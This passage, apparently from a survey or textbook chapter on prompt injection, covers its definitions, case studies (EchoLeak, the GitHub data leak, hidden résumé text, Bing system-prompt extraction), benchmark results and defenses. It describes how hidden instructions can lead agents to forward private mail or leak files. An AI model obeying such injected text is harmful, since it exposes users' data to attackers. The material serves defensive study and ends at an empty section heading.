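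Others define prompt injection more narrowly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, describes it as an instruction that an attacker hides "within content an agent will process during a task". This excludes a user persuading a chatbot to ignore its instructions. Willison, in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, defines it as an attack on applications built on language models. On that view, a model outside any application can be vulnerable to jailbreaks but not to prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks and prompt injection in separate sections.

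Whether the attack on the recruitment bot was direct or indirect depends on who counts as the user. The strangers who hijacked it typed messages and got replies, much like users of a chatbot, and if they were its users, the attack was direct. But the bot worked for the startup and read strangers' posts on its behalf, much as an assistant reads web pages. If the startup was the user, the attack was indirect.

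The choice of definition affects published figures. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect attacks therefore succeeded almost 300 times as often (2.87% versus 0.01%). A company that quoted only the first figure would give customers little idea of the danger from web pages and email.

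### Why agents raise the stakes

The lentil soup injection could at worst add a misleading sentence, because the assistant could only write text. An agent can also act, and it may have access to private data. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for the reader's AI agent to forward a month of internal messages to the attacker. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden instructions and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim and can send the same email to a thousand people.

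Willison later gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the three conditions that make this kind of theft possible: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails. Other kinds of harm don't require all three. For example, an attacker can delete a user's files through an agent that reads untrusted content and can delete files, even if the agent can't send information out.

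Microsoft has confirmed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and documents to answer employees' questions. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data by emailing an employee. The outsider needed only the employee's address, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak or CVE-2025-32711, and said it had not affected any customers.

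OpenAI made a similar disclosure about ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), OpenAI's internal tests found a new class of prompt injection attacks. The company trained a new model and strengthened the safeguards around it, but warned that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon. In both cases, testers found the weakness before any known theft. These disclosures are good evidence that widely used products were vulnerable, but they don't show how often criminals exploit such weaknesses.

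### How often attacks succeed

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, is an influential benchmark of how well agents resist prompt injection. It simulates an office, a chat service, a bank and a travel agency, and gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill. In its 629 security tests, something the agent reads during a task contains an attacker's instruction, perhaps to send money to a different account. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

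Agents in 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even when nobody attacked them. With one attempt per test, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and a separate attack detector cut this to 8%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives no AgentDojo result and warns that a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

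The September 2026 card instead reports several newer tests, most based on attacks from the security firm Gray Swan. Fable 5.1 is a useful example because Anthropic gives the number of attempts in each test. The last column shows the results after Anthropic added safeguards against prompt injection.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed per scenario | Success per attempt | Attacker succeeds at least once | At least once, with added safeguards |
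|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% | Not tested |
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 scenarios | 0 of 110 |

The same model can look almost immune or easy to hijack, depending on the test. The benchmark in the first row uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Gray Swan chose them because they worked against many models, and none was written for Fable 5.1. In the coding tests, an automated attacker had practiced on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic calls the test with the stronger attacker highly permissive, because real attackers seldom know exactly what system they face, and they risk detection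 each time they try.

An attacker who emails a message containing a prompt injection to 100,000 people gets 100,000 attempts, and each recipient sees at most one. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 100 of those attempts would work if every recipient's agent read the email.

The number of attempts matters a great deal, but its effect is hard to predict. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

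1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With the added safeguards, the older coding attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts. Over 200 attempts, the formula gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the attacker should have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but it broke only 18. The successes must have clustered in unusually easy scenarios. A company that deploys an agent can't assume that the average applies to it, because its setup may resemble one of the easy scenarios.

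Many of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 actually went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which handles requests that Anthropic's classifier flags for dangerous cybersecurity content. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This may make Fable 5.1 look more resistant than it is, since the classifier may have passed on the more dangerous requests. Still, a safeguard against misuse by users left the product more open to attacks by third parties, which is a good reason to test for the two separately.

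A model's score can also change even if the model stays the same. In July, The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on 2.0% of the Gray Swan benchmark. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. By then, the results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the tests included the switch to older models.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. On the September version of the benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among other companies' models, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard misuse classifiers, while the others ran with whatever safeguards their developers include in the public versions. A gap that wide probably reflects a real difference. But VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta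 in June 2026 and found that the four report on prompt injection so differently that quick comparisons are unreliable.

Successive OpenAI models show the same weakness to indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 seldom failed against attacks made directly through chat but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content. GPT-6 Sol's two scores follow the same pattern.

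Attack success rates have nevertheless fallen sharply overall. In late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of cases with ten attempts and 63% with 100, which were lower rates than its competitors had. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, show that attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time when the model controlled a computer through its screen without safeguards. For Fable 5.1, seven months later, the equivalent figure was 2 of 14 scenarios, or about 14%. Anthropic may have changed the attacks in the meantime, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

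Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported, but that in some circumstances it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5.2, in November.

### Training models to rank instructions

One defense trains the model to prioritize instructions according to their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, ranks the developer's system prompt highest, then the user's messages, then anything that arrives through tools, such as a web page. Training examples include conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it fits with the higher ones. For example, a model asked to install software can follow the steps in the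 manual, but a model asked to summarize a text should ignore an order in that text to praise the soup.

Developers also train models on attacks, much as they do with image classifiers. OpenAI's GPT-Red is an automated attacker that learns through self-play, in which attacking and defending models train against each other. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses before release and to make its models more robust.

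Neither method is guaranteed to work, because the model still makes the decision and can get it wrong. Training can also go too far. A model that has learned to distrust tool results may refuse to follow a manual even when the user asks it to.

### Detecting injected instructions

Detectors look for signs of an attack without relying on the model's own judgment. Many Anthropic products use what the company calls probes, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In some products, a second classifier examines the action the model is about to take and can block it. An attack on those products has to get past both checks, which is harder than getting past either one.

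The table shows how much the measured benefit of such defenses can depend on the test. In web browsing, the two layers together reduced the number of broken scenarios from 10 to zero, but the testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and had not designed them to beat the two layers. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the success rate per attempt from 56.87% to 12.80%. Because the attacker could keep trying, it still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38 without the probes.

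Detectors also flag harmless text. An article about prompt injection may quote several attacks, as Willison's original post does, and an assistant that refused to read such pages would be of little use to a security researcher. A detector that blocks only the most obvious cases will cause fewer interruptions but miss the attacks that look most like normal writing, which is a serious drawback if attackers have become subtler. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI said in its March 2026 guidance that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people through plausible stories) more than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions.

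### Limiting what a deceived model can do

According to Penligent's summary, the same guidance recommends designing systems so that a successful manipulation can do only limited damage. The simplest measures remove part of Willison's trifecta. A company can let an agent read web pages but not private mail, or let it draft messages that only a person can send. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold however cleverly the attacker writes.

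More elaborate designs split the work between two models. In 2023 Willison proposed giving tools to one model that never sees untrusted text, and having a second model without tools read that text. If the second model reads an email containing an instruction to forward the inbox, it cannot carry it out.

This leaves a gap when an action depends on something in the untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to send a report to the address given in some meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can redirect the report by changing the address, without inserting a command.

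Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues addressed this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) with a system called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a short program before the system reads any untrusted data. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and checks that record against a security policy before every action. When the program is about to send the report, the record shows that the address came from the notes, which other people can edit. The software can then refuse to send it or ask the user.

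CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%. That is a modest loss in exchange for a guarantee, but the design has other drawbacks. Someone has to write the policies, and the user may have to approve actions that a less restricted agent would carry out without asking. People who see many approval requests tend to start accepting them without reading them. The design also works poorly for tasks that the model can't plan in advance, such as "deal with whatever this email asks for", where the agent must read the untrusted text to determine what to do.

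The guarantee covers only an agent's actions, so the text the agent writes can be false. Under any of these designs, a model that reads the lentil soup page can still end its summary by calling the soup the best in the county, because writing this requires no tools.

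## Whether prompt injection is evasion, extraction or a separate kind of attack

Whoever wrote the lentil soup page made a deployed model's summary misleading by changing what the model read, which resembles evasion. An attacker can also use this trick to steal a month of email, which resembles extraction, and the trick itself is similar to an old attack on databases. Researchers and security agencies disagree about where prompt injection belongs. The classification matters in practice because different people are responsible for a model and for the software around it, and the two need different tests.

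### The argument that it is evasion

The argument runs as follows:

1. Evasion means changing an input to a deployed model so that the model gets it wrong.
2. Someone who injects a prompt adds text to a deployed model's input and leaves its training alone.
3. A model that obeys the added text gets its input wrong, because it departs from the instructions it should be following.
4. Prompt injection is therefore a form of evasion.

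In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call prompt injection and jailbreaks "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers have studied for a decade. Some methods have carried over. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on language models that use gradients to search for effective text, as earlier attacks on text classifiers did. They also describe a defense called SmoothLLM, which combines a model's answers to several randomly altered copies of a prompt, an idea borrowed from randomized smoothing. *LocalAlign* (2026) adapts adversarial training by training models on injections designed to produce answers close to the correct one, because such injections are more likely to get past existing defenses.

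One objection to classing prompt injection as evasion is that the attacker isn't limited to a small change to the input. The attacker can write anything, in any document the model will read, and can spread the attack over several exchanges. Rando and colleagues conclude that this makes it inherently difficult to create a standard simplified problem for testing defenses. The lack of a limit is a reason not to call prompt injections adversarial examples in the narrow sense, but they can still count as evasion, which also covers unbounded attacks such as spam sent as pictures.

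The lack of a correct label is a more serious difficulty. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send a report to a supervisor, and an injected instruction makes the agent send it to the attacker as well. The supervisor receives the right report, so the agent has completed its task correctly, and the harm comes from sending the second copy. The third premise holds only if "wrong" includes anything the agent does without authority.

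Chang and colleagues also point out that the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate request. Suppose a document tells its reader to send the finished report to a certain address. An agent asked to summarize the document should treat that sentence as content, but an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions should obey it. Nobody can label this document as an attack without knowing the user's request, whereas a doctored photograph of a panda still shows a panda whatever the user wants.

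In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) use the task to distinguish prompt injection from other attacks. Here, s is the application's instruction, x is the data it applies to, f is the model, and "+" joins two pieces of text. An attacker turns x into x′.

- With an adversarial example, the model still carries out s but gives the wrong answer.
- With a prompt injection, x′ contains another instruction, s′, and f(s + x′) is the answer to s′.

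Rewording a spam post so that a model labels it legitimate leaves the model's task unchanged, whereas a post that makes the model print a web address instead of a label replaces the task.

Liu and colleagues built a detector that depends on this difference. It asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model follows an instruction in the text instead, its output lacks the key. They trained this model to be unusually easy to hijack, which makes the detector more sensitive. In their tests it missed at most 7% of the contaminated texts from existing attacks and raised almost no false alarms. It worked less well when the attacker's task was the same as the application's, such as deciding whether a post is spam. In that case the attacker needs only data that lead to the wrong answer, not a new instruction, so an adversarial example is enough,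 and prompt injection and evasion overlap.

A last objection to classing prompt injection as evasion is that the model interprets the text correctly but follows instructions from the wrong party. If it forwards an inbox at an attacker's direction, it has misjudged the authority of those instructions, which is a different error from a classifier's mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking, and found that they identify the speaker by how the text sounds instead of by the label that marks its source. Attacks on leading models succeeded 60% of the time when the text imitated the model's own reasoning, and almost never otherwise. The degree of confusion about the speaker, measured before the model wrote its first token, predicted whether an attack would work.

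If they are right, the model does misclassify the text's author. The question of who wrote a text has a correct answer even when the user's request does not. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a model may correctly identify a sentence as part of an installation manual and still follow a malicious step in it when the user has told it to follow the manual.

Prompt injection is evasion if evasion covers any input that makes a deployed model misbehave. But researchers developed most of their robustness tests, and all of their robustness certificates, for a narrower problem in which the attacker can change an input only within a set limit, and prompt injection fits that problem poorly.

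### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, and his argument locates the flaw in applications:

1. An application joins its developer's trusted instructions and someone else's untrusted text into one prompt.
2. The untrusted text can then take effect as an instruction.
3. If an application doesn't join the two, there is nothing to inject into.
4. The flaw is therefore in the application's design.

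The third premise comes from Willison's definition, which says that an attack without this joining is not prompt injection.

Many databases take commands from programs in a language called SQL. Suppose a website asks for a username and inserts it into a command that means "find the user with this name". A visitor can type punctuation that closes the name early, followed by a second command, and the database will run both. In Willison's example, the second command deletes the table of users.

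Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank for the user's name, and separately sends the name the visitor typed. The database treats whatever arrives in the blank as a name to search for, so nothing the visitor types can become a command.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested in 2023 that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, the NCSC published a warning against the comparison, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C argues that parameterized queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the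 text so far.

On this account, developers who mark untrusted text, or train the model to give it less weight, are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. These measures can make attacks harder, but David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection. He worries that experienced web developers will expect an equivalent cure and build systems that depend on it. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases, and safer methods became standard only after a decade of leaks.

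David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. For example, a stranger who can't read a user's mailbox can email instructions to an assistant that can. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While reading a stranger's email, an assistant would then lose access to any tool that the developer wouldn't let the stranger use.

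This reply is convincing about the fix, and by 2023 Willison himself had come to doubt a parameterized one. It is less convincing against his claim about where the danger arises. A model with no private data, no tools and no text from third parties gives an outside attacker nothing to exploit, and the application's developer decides whether to add them. Some of the separation can also be restored outside the model, as CaMeL does by writing its plan before any untrusted text arrives. But the flaw can't lie only in applications, because the same application can be much safer with one model than with another.

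### A route to several goals

A third argument starts from NIST's four goals:

1. Terms such as extraction and misuse describe what an attacker gains.
2. An attacker can use prompt injection to slow a system down, falsify its output, obtain private information or get around restrictions.
3. A technique that serves all of these goals is not a subtype of any one of them.
4. Prompt injection is therefore a route to an attacker's goal, and not a kind of extraction, even when someone uses it to steal.

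NIST's index supports the second premise because it lists prompt injection under all four goals. According to *LLM Prompt Injection*, an entry in MITRE's public catalog of attacks on AI, an injection may be only a foothold for later steps.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't distinguish prompt injection from other attacks, because it is normal for a technique to serve several goals. The same index lists data poisoning under both availability and integrity, and backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy.

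### What each term describes

The three terms describe different aspects of an attack, which makes the three arguments easier to reconcile. "Evasion" describes when the attack happens (during deployment) and its effect (a wrong output). "Extraction" describes the goal, taking something from the model. "Prompt injection" describes the channel, text that the model treats as an instruction. One attack can therefore fit all three descriptions.

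*PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) separates prompt injection from jailbreaks in the same way. It defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attempt to get content that the model's safety training makes it refuse. It defines prompt injection by its method, as the use of an attacker's text to override the instructions of an application or user. Neither category contains the other, because making a translation tool write computer code is only an injection, while getting forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak.

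The table gives the typical form of each attack.

| Attack | Stage | Access the attacker needs | Goal | Usual victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Control of an input | A wrong output | Whoever relies on the output |
| Poisoning | Training | Control of some training data or of the model | A model that fails generally, on chosen inputs or on a trigger | The model's users and developer |
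| Model extraction | Deployment | Query access | The model's parameters, structure or behavior | The company that owns the model |
| Training-data extraction | Deployment | Query access, sometimes the parameters | Pieces of the training data | The people whose data the model learned from |
| Direct prompt injection | Deployment | Query access | Any of NIST's four goals | The company that runs the application |
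| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Control of something the model will read | Usually disruption, false output or theft of information | The user |
| Jailbreak | Deployment | Query access, sometimes the parameters | Output that the developer has restricted | Outsiders or the developer |

### Five cases

David C describes a recruitment system that uses a language model to check whether each résumé meets an employer's requirements. A candidate hides text in the résumé that instructs the model to approve it for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, and it is also evasion in a fairly strict sense. The hidden text doesn't change the assessment the résumé deserves, so researchers can measure success by comparing the model's verdicts with and without the text.

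Suppose another candidate hides a list of impressive but false qualifications in the same invisible type. This is evasion without prompt injection, because the résumé contains false data but no instruction, much like spam padded with innocent words. A detector that looks for commands might catch the first résumé but would probably miss the second. Software that passes on only the text a human can see would stop both.

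Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration against an agent connected to GitHub, a service where programmers store code. The attacker only had to post a problem report in a public project. When the user asked the agent to deal with the report, the agent also copied information from the user's private projects into the public one.

The agent did the requested work, so the attack counts as evasion only if an unauthorized action counts as a wrong output. The attacker's goal was theft, but the target was private files that the model read while in use, so this was neither model extraction nor training-data extraction. An incident report would need both "prompt injection" for the method and "privacy compromise" for the result.

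IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions it operates under, by asking for it in the right way. Vassilev and colleagues call this prompt extraction. They cite research in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

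The attack uses direct prompt injection for extraction, though here too the attacker takes nothing the model learned in training. Since the company knows its system prompt, it can check each reply for pieces of it, but Vassilev and colleagues say nobody has yet proved such defenses rigorous.

An attacker can alter a photograph so that a shopping assistant treats it as a command to recommend a particular brand. Damianakis and Psounis classify this as ordinary prompt injection if the photograph contains a written instruction, but they exclude it from their catalog if the attacker has only adjusted the pixels, without adding readable text.

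The user may see the same recommendation either way, but the two pictures call for different defenses. Text-recognition software could find the instruction in the first picture but would find nothing in the second. The second attacker might use gradients and keep the change to each pixel within a limit such as 8/255, so researchers could test the model as they would any image classifier. The second picture is the best support for classifying prompt injection as evasion, because the attack is an adversarial example in every technical respect and has the effect of a prompt injection.

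Many applications look up documents in an index and add them to the model's input. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied an intrusion detector that classifies network traffic by looking up similar past records. They tested two ways to corrupt it. One was to plant records of real attacks with the label "benign", and the other was to add an instruction to a legitimate record.

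The two attacks needed different defenses. The most useful protection against false labels was checking whether each record resembled others with the same label. With the defenses in place, the detector kept all of its normal performance when 1% of the records were false and 57% when 30% were. The injected instructions changed the detector's answer in 35 to 55% of cases when it looked up one record, but in 0.6 to 2.4% when it looked up several. Even without an attack, the detector was much less accurate than a conventional classifier, so these figures may not apply to better systems.

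Apurba and colleagues call the false records "knowledge poisoning", but the attack leaves the model's training data and parameters unchanged. Removing the records would end the attack, whereas a model trained on poisoned data stays compromised after the data is removed. The attack is closest to evasion, since the attacker changes what a deployed model reads and causes a wrong answer. It isn't prompt injection, because the records contain no instructions. It also shows a limit of the SQL comparison, since a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still treat a false document as true.

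Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a prompt injection in a document caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to save an instruction in its long-term memory, where it affected later conversations. This resembles poisoning because the effect lasts, but the user can remove it by clearing the memory, without retraining the model.

### How official and industry schemes place these attacks

NIST first divides attacks by the type of system. Its index lists evasion only for predictive systems and prompt injection only for generative ones, which makes them look like separate kinds of attack even though a language model can do a classifier's job. If a company uses a language model to filter spam, padding a message with innocent words to get past the filter is evasion, yet NIST's generative index has no entry of that name. Vassilev and colleagues say that many attacks on predictive systems also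 apply to generative ones, so the missing entry is more a gap in the index than a claim that such attacks can't happen.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to do at that step. An unofficial copy of its prompt injection entry, insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, places the technique under Execution, which ATLAS defines as running malicious code. This is close to Willison's comparison, since it treats injected text much like a program. ATLAS also has a tactic called Defense Evasion, but it means avoiding detection by security software that uses AI, so it covers disguised malware but not an altered stop sign.

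The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* reports that OWASP's 2025 list treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and that MITRE does the same. The claim about MITRE is doubtful, because MITRE has a separate entry, *LLM Jailbreak*, which includes jailbreaks that change the model's weights rather than use a prompt.

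Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including those that screen job applications, to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (or model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws as threats, but not prompt injection. However, it describes evasion as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and a résumé with a hidden instruction fits that description.

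The GitHub case is harder to classify as evasion, though it could count as a confidentiality attack, and the general requirement about third parties would cover it either way. The choice of category therefore probably has little effect on whether the law applies to indirect prompt injection, but it may affect which safeguards a company thinks to document. A user who jailbreaks a system is the hardest case to classify, because it is unclear whether an authorized user is a third party.

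### Who must fix the flaw, and which tests apply

A company that builds an email assistant on another company's model usually can't change how the model was trained. If it regards prompt injection purely as evasion, it may wait for the model's developer to release a more robust version. If it expects a fix like the one for SQL injection, it may buy a filter and do nothing more. David C warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection. According to him, the model's developer can make attacks less likely to succeed, but the company has to limit what a successful attack can do.

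Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects to sorting attacks by type at all, because it hides which component needs repair. The term "adversarial inputs" can describe both a gradient-based change to an input and a false entry in an agent's memory, but a developer has to deal with the first in the model and the second in the software that manages the memory. This is a good reason for engineers to start with a diagram of the system, though they will still need the attack categories to know what to look for.

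How researchers classify prompt injection also affects how they test defenses against it. Nasr and colleagues argue that if it is a form of evasion, an old problem, researchers should use adaptive attacks, as they learned to do for image classifiers. But copying the older tests exactly would make the testing too weak, because they rely on automated searches, and skilled people are still better than those searches at attacking language models.

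Someone who sees prompt injection as an application flaw would test the whole product and assume that the model can be fooled. Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing systems on that assumption. The tester then checks which files the agent could read, where it could send them and whether ordinary software would stop it. A model's average resistance to attack does not measure any of these things.

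If prompt injection is a route to several goals, passing a test for one goal doesn't show that a defense works against the others. Chang and colleagues give the example of an invoice for $500 that contains an instruction to report the total as $50. A defense that restricts an agent to approved actions would block an unauthorized payment but not this attack, because the user asked for a summary. A test that checks only whether the agent completed the user's task would miss an attack that also sent the attacker a copy of the report.

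## How defenses are tested and what the tests have shown

A test of a defense measures how often attacks get past it, so the result depends on which attacks the testers try. Researchers have repeatedly reported near-perfect scores for defenses that failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. This happened first with image classifiers and then with language models.

### Static and adaptive tests

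A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, usually ones that worked against earlier systems. In an adaptive test, the testers study the defense, design attacks to beat it, and revise those attacks when they fail.

Suppose a developer tests a filter on 1,000 known prompt injections and it blocks 990, for a static attack success rate of 1%. An attacker then rewords one of the blocked messages until it gets through, and the new wording works every time. This attacker's success rate is 100%, which the developer could not have predicted from the static test.

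Write S(a) for the success rate of an attack a against the finished defense. A test finds the highest S(a) among the attacks that the testers tried, while security depends on the highest S(a) among all the attacks that the threat model permits:

highest S(a) among attacks tried ≤ highest S(a) among attacks permitted

Testing can show that a defense is broken but can't prove that it is secure. An adaptive test pushes the measured attack success rate up towards the worst-case rate, whereas a static test may leave it far below. Failing a static test is informative, but passing one is very weak evidence about the worst case.

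Random testing can miss failures that an attacker could find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker would search for it deliberately.

Static tests are still an easy way to check that old attacks no longer work, but they often find little else in recent models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising the requests in fixed ways almost never worked, and most of the jailbreaks that succeeded came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

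### The record with image classifiers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Many failed even against an attacker who didn't know which method was in use. The 2018 study of "obfuscated gradients" bypassed seven of nine defenses. Nasr and colleagues cite re-tests from 2020 with similar results, and report the same trend for defenses against poisoning, backdoors and membership inference.

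A common cause was gradient masking, in which a defense makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, if a classifier rounds its score to the nearest whole number, most tiny changes to an image leave the score the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which changes would fool the classifier. An attacker can still find images that do by working on a similar model without the rounding, or by querying the classifier to see which larger changes move the score.

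Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist. A defense's designers should state a threat model, assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, and attack the complete system with methods tailored to it. They may keep a secret, as Kerckhoffs's principle allows, but only if they can easily replace it and an attacker can't learn it through queries. They should also test with attacks they didn't use in training, since the model may have adapted specifically to the ones they did.

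Some of the checks can expose a faulty test:

- An attack that takes many small steps should succeed more often than a one-step attack.
- Attacks should succeed more often as the limit on changes grows, until the model does no better than guessing.
- Attacks that use gradients should nearly always beat attacks that don't. If they do worse, the defense is probably masking its gradients.

The checklist also includes reporting results for each image. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. Reporting only the best single attack would give a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker can choose a different attack for each image, so the true figure is zero.

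These rules also apply to attackers. If researchers claim that a defense resists only changes below a certain size, an attack that makes a larger change may show that the defense has limited practical value, but it doesn't disprove their claim. Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to publish their code and trained models. The team that re-tested the 2018 defenses had spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them.

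Carlini and colleagues call the checklist's items "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defense might satisfy every item and the best-known version of adversarial training did not satisfy them all.

### Why detection is not a shortcut

Many of the broken defenses tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of labeling them correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that there is a limit to how much easier detection can be.

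In this proof, a detector is a classifier that can reject an input instead of labeling it. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that always gives a label. Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, which is at most ε/2 away.

1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a label, use that label.
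2. If it rejects x′, search all the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and use the label it gives that image.

The search always finds an image, because the original image x lies within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the label is correct. A detector robust at distance ε therefore yields a classifier robust at ε/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

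Researchers can check claims about detectors against the better-tested results for classifiers, because a detector that withstands changes of a given size implies a classifier that withstands changes half as large. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's claimed robust accuracy of 75% implied a classifier with the same accuracy against changes half as large, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Another reported good results on handwritten digits for changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could turn one digit into another.

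Either the designers of these detectors had unknowingly made a major breakthrough, or their tests were too weak. The theorem doesn't prove which, but most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later researchers broke many of them.

Useful detection is still possible, because a detector may withstand changes twice as large as a classifier can. Provable defenses fit this pattern. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. The search in step 2 is also far too slow to run in practice, so an efficient detector could exist even if no efficient classifier does. Tramèr doubted that this computational gap would help much, because a shortage of data seemed to limit robustness more than a shortage of computation. The later finding that larger models help more than extra data somewhat weakens that argument.

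The proof needs a measure of distance that obeys the ordinary rules of geometry, including the triangle inequality, which lets the two halves add up to ε. The usual measure for stickers on objects breaks that rule, and prompt injection has no agreed measure. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that filters for injected instructions must fail, and the case against them comes from experiments.

### Twelve defenses for language models

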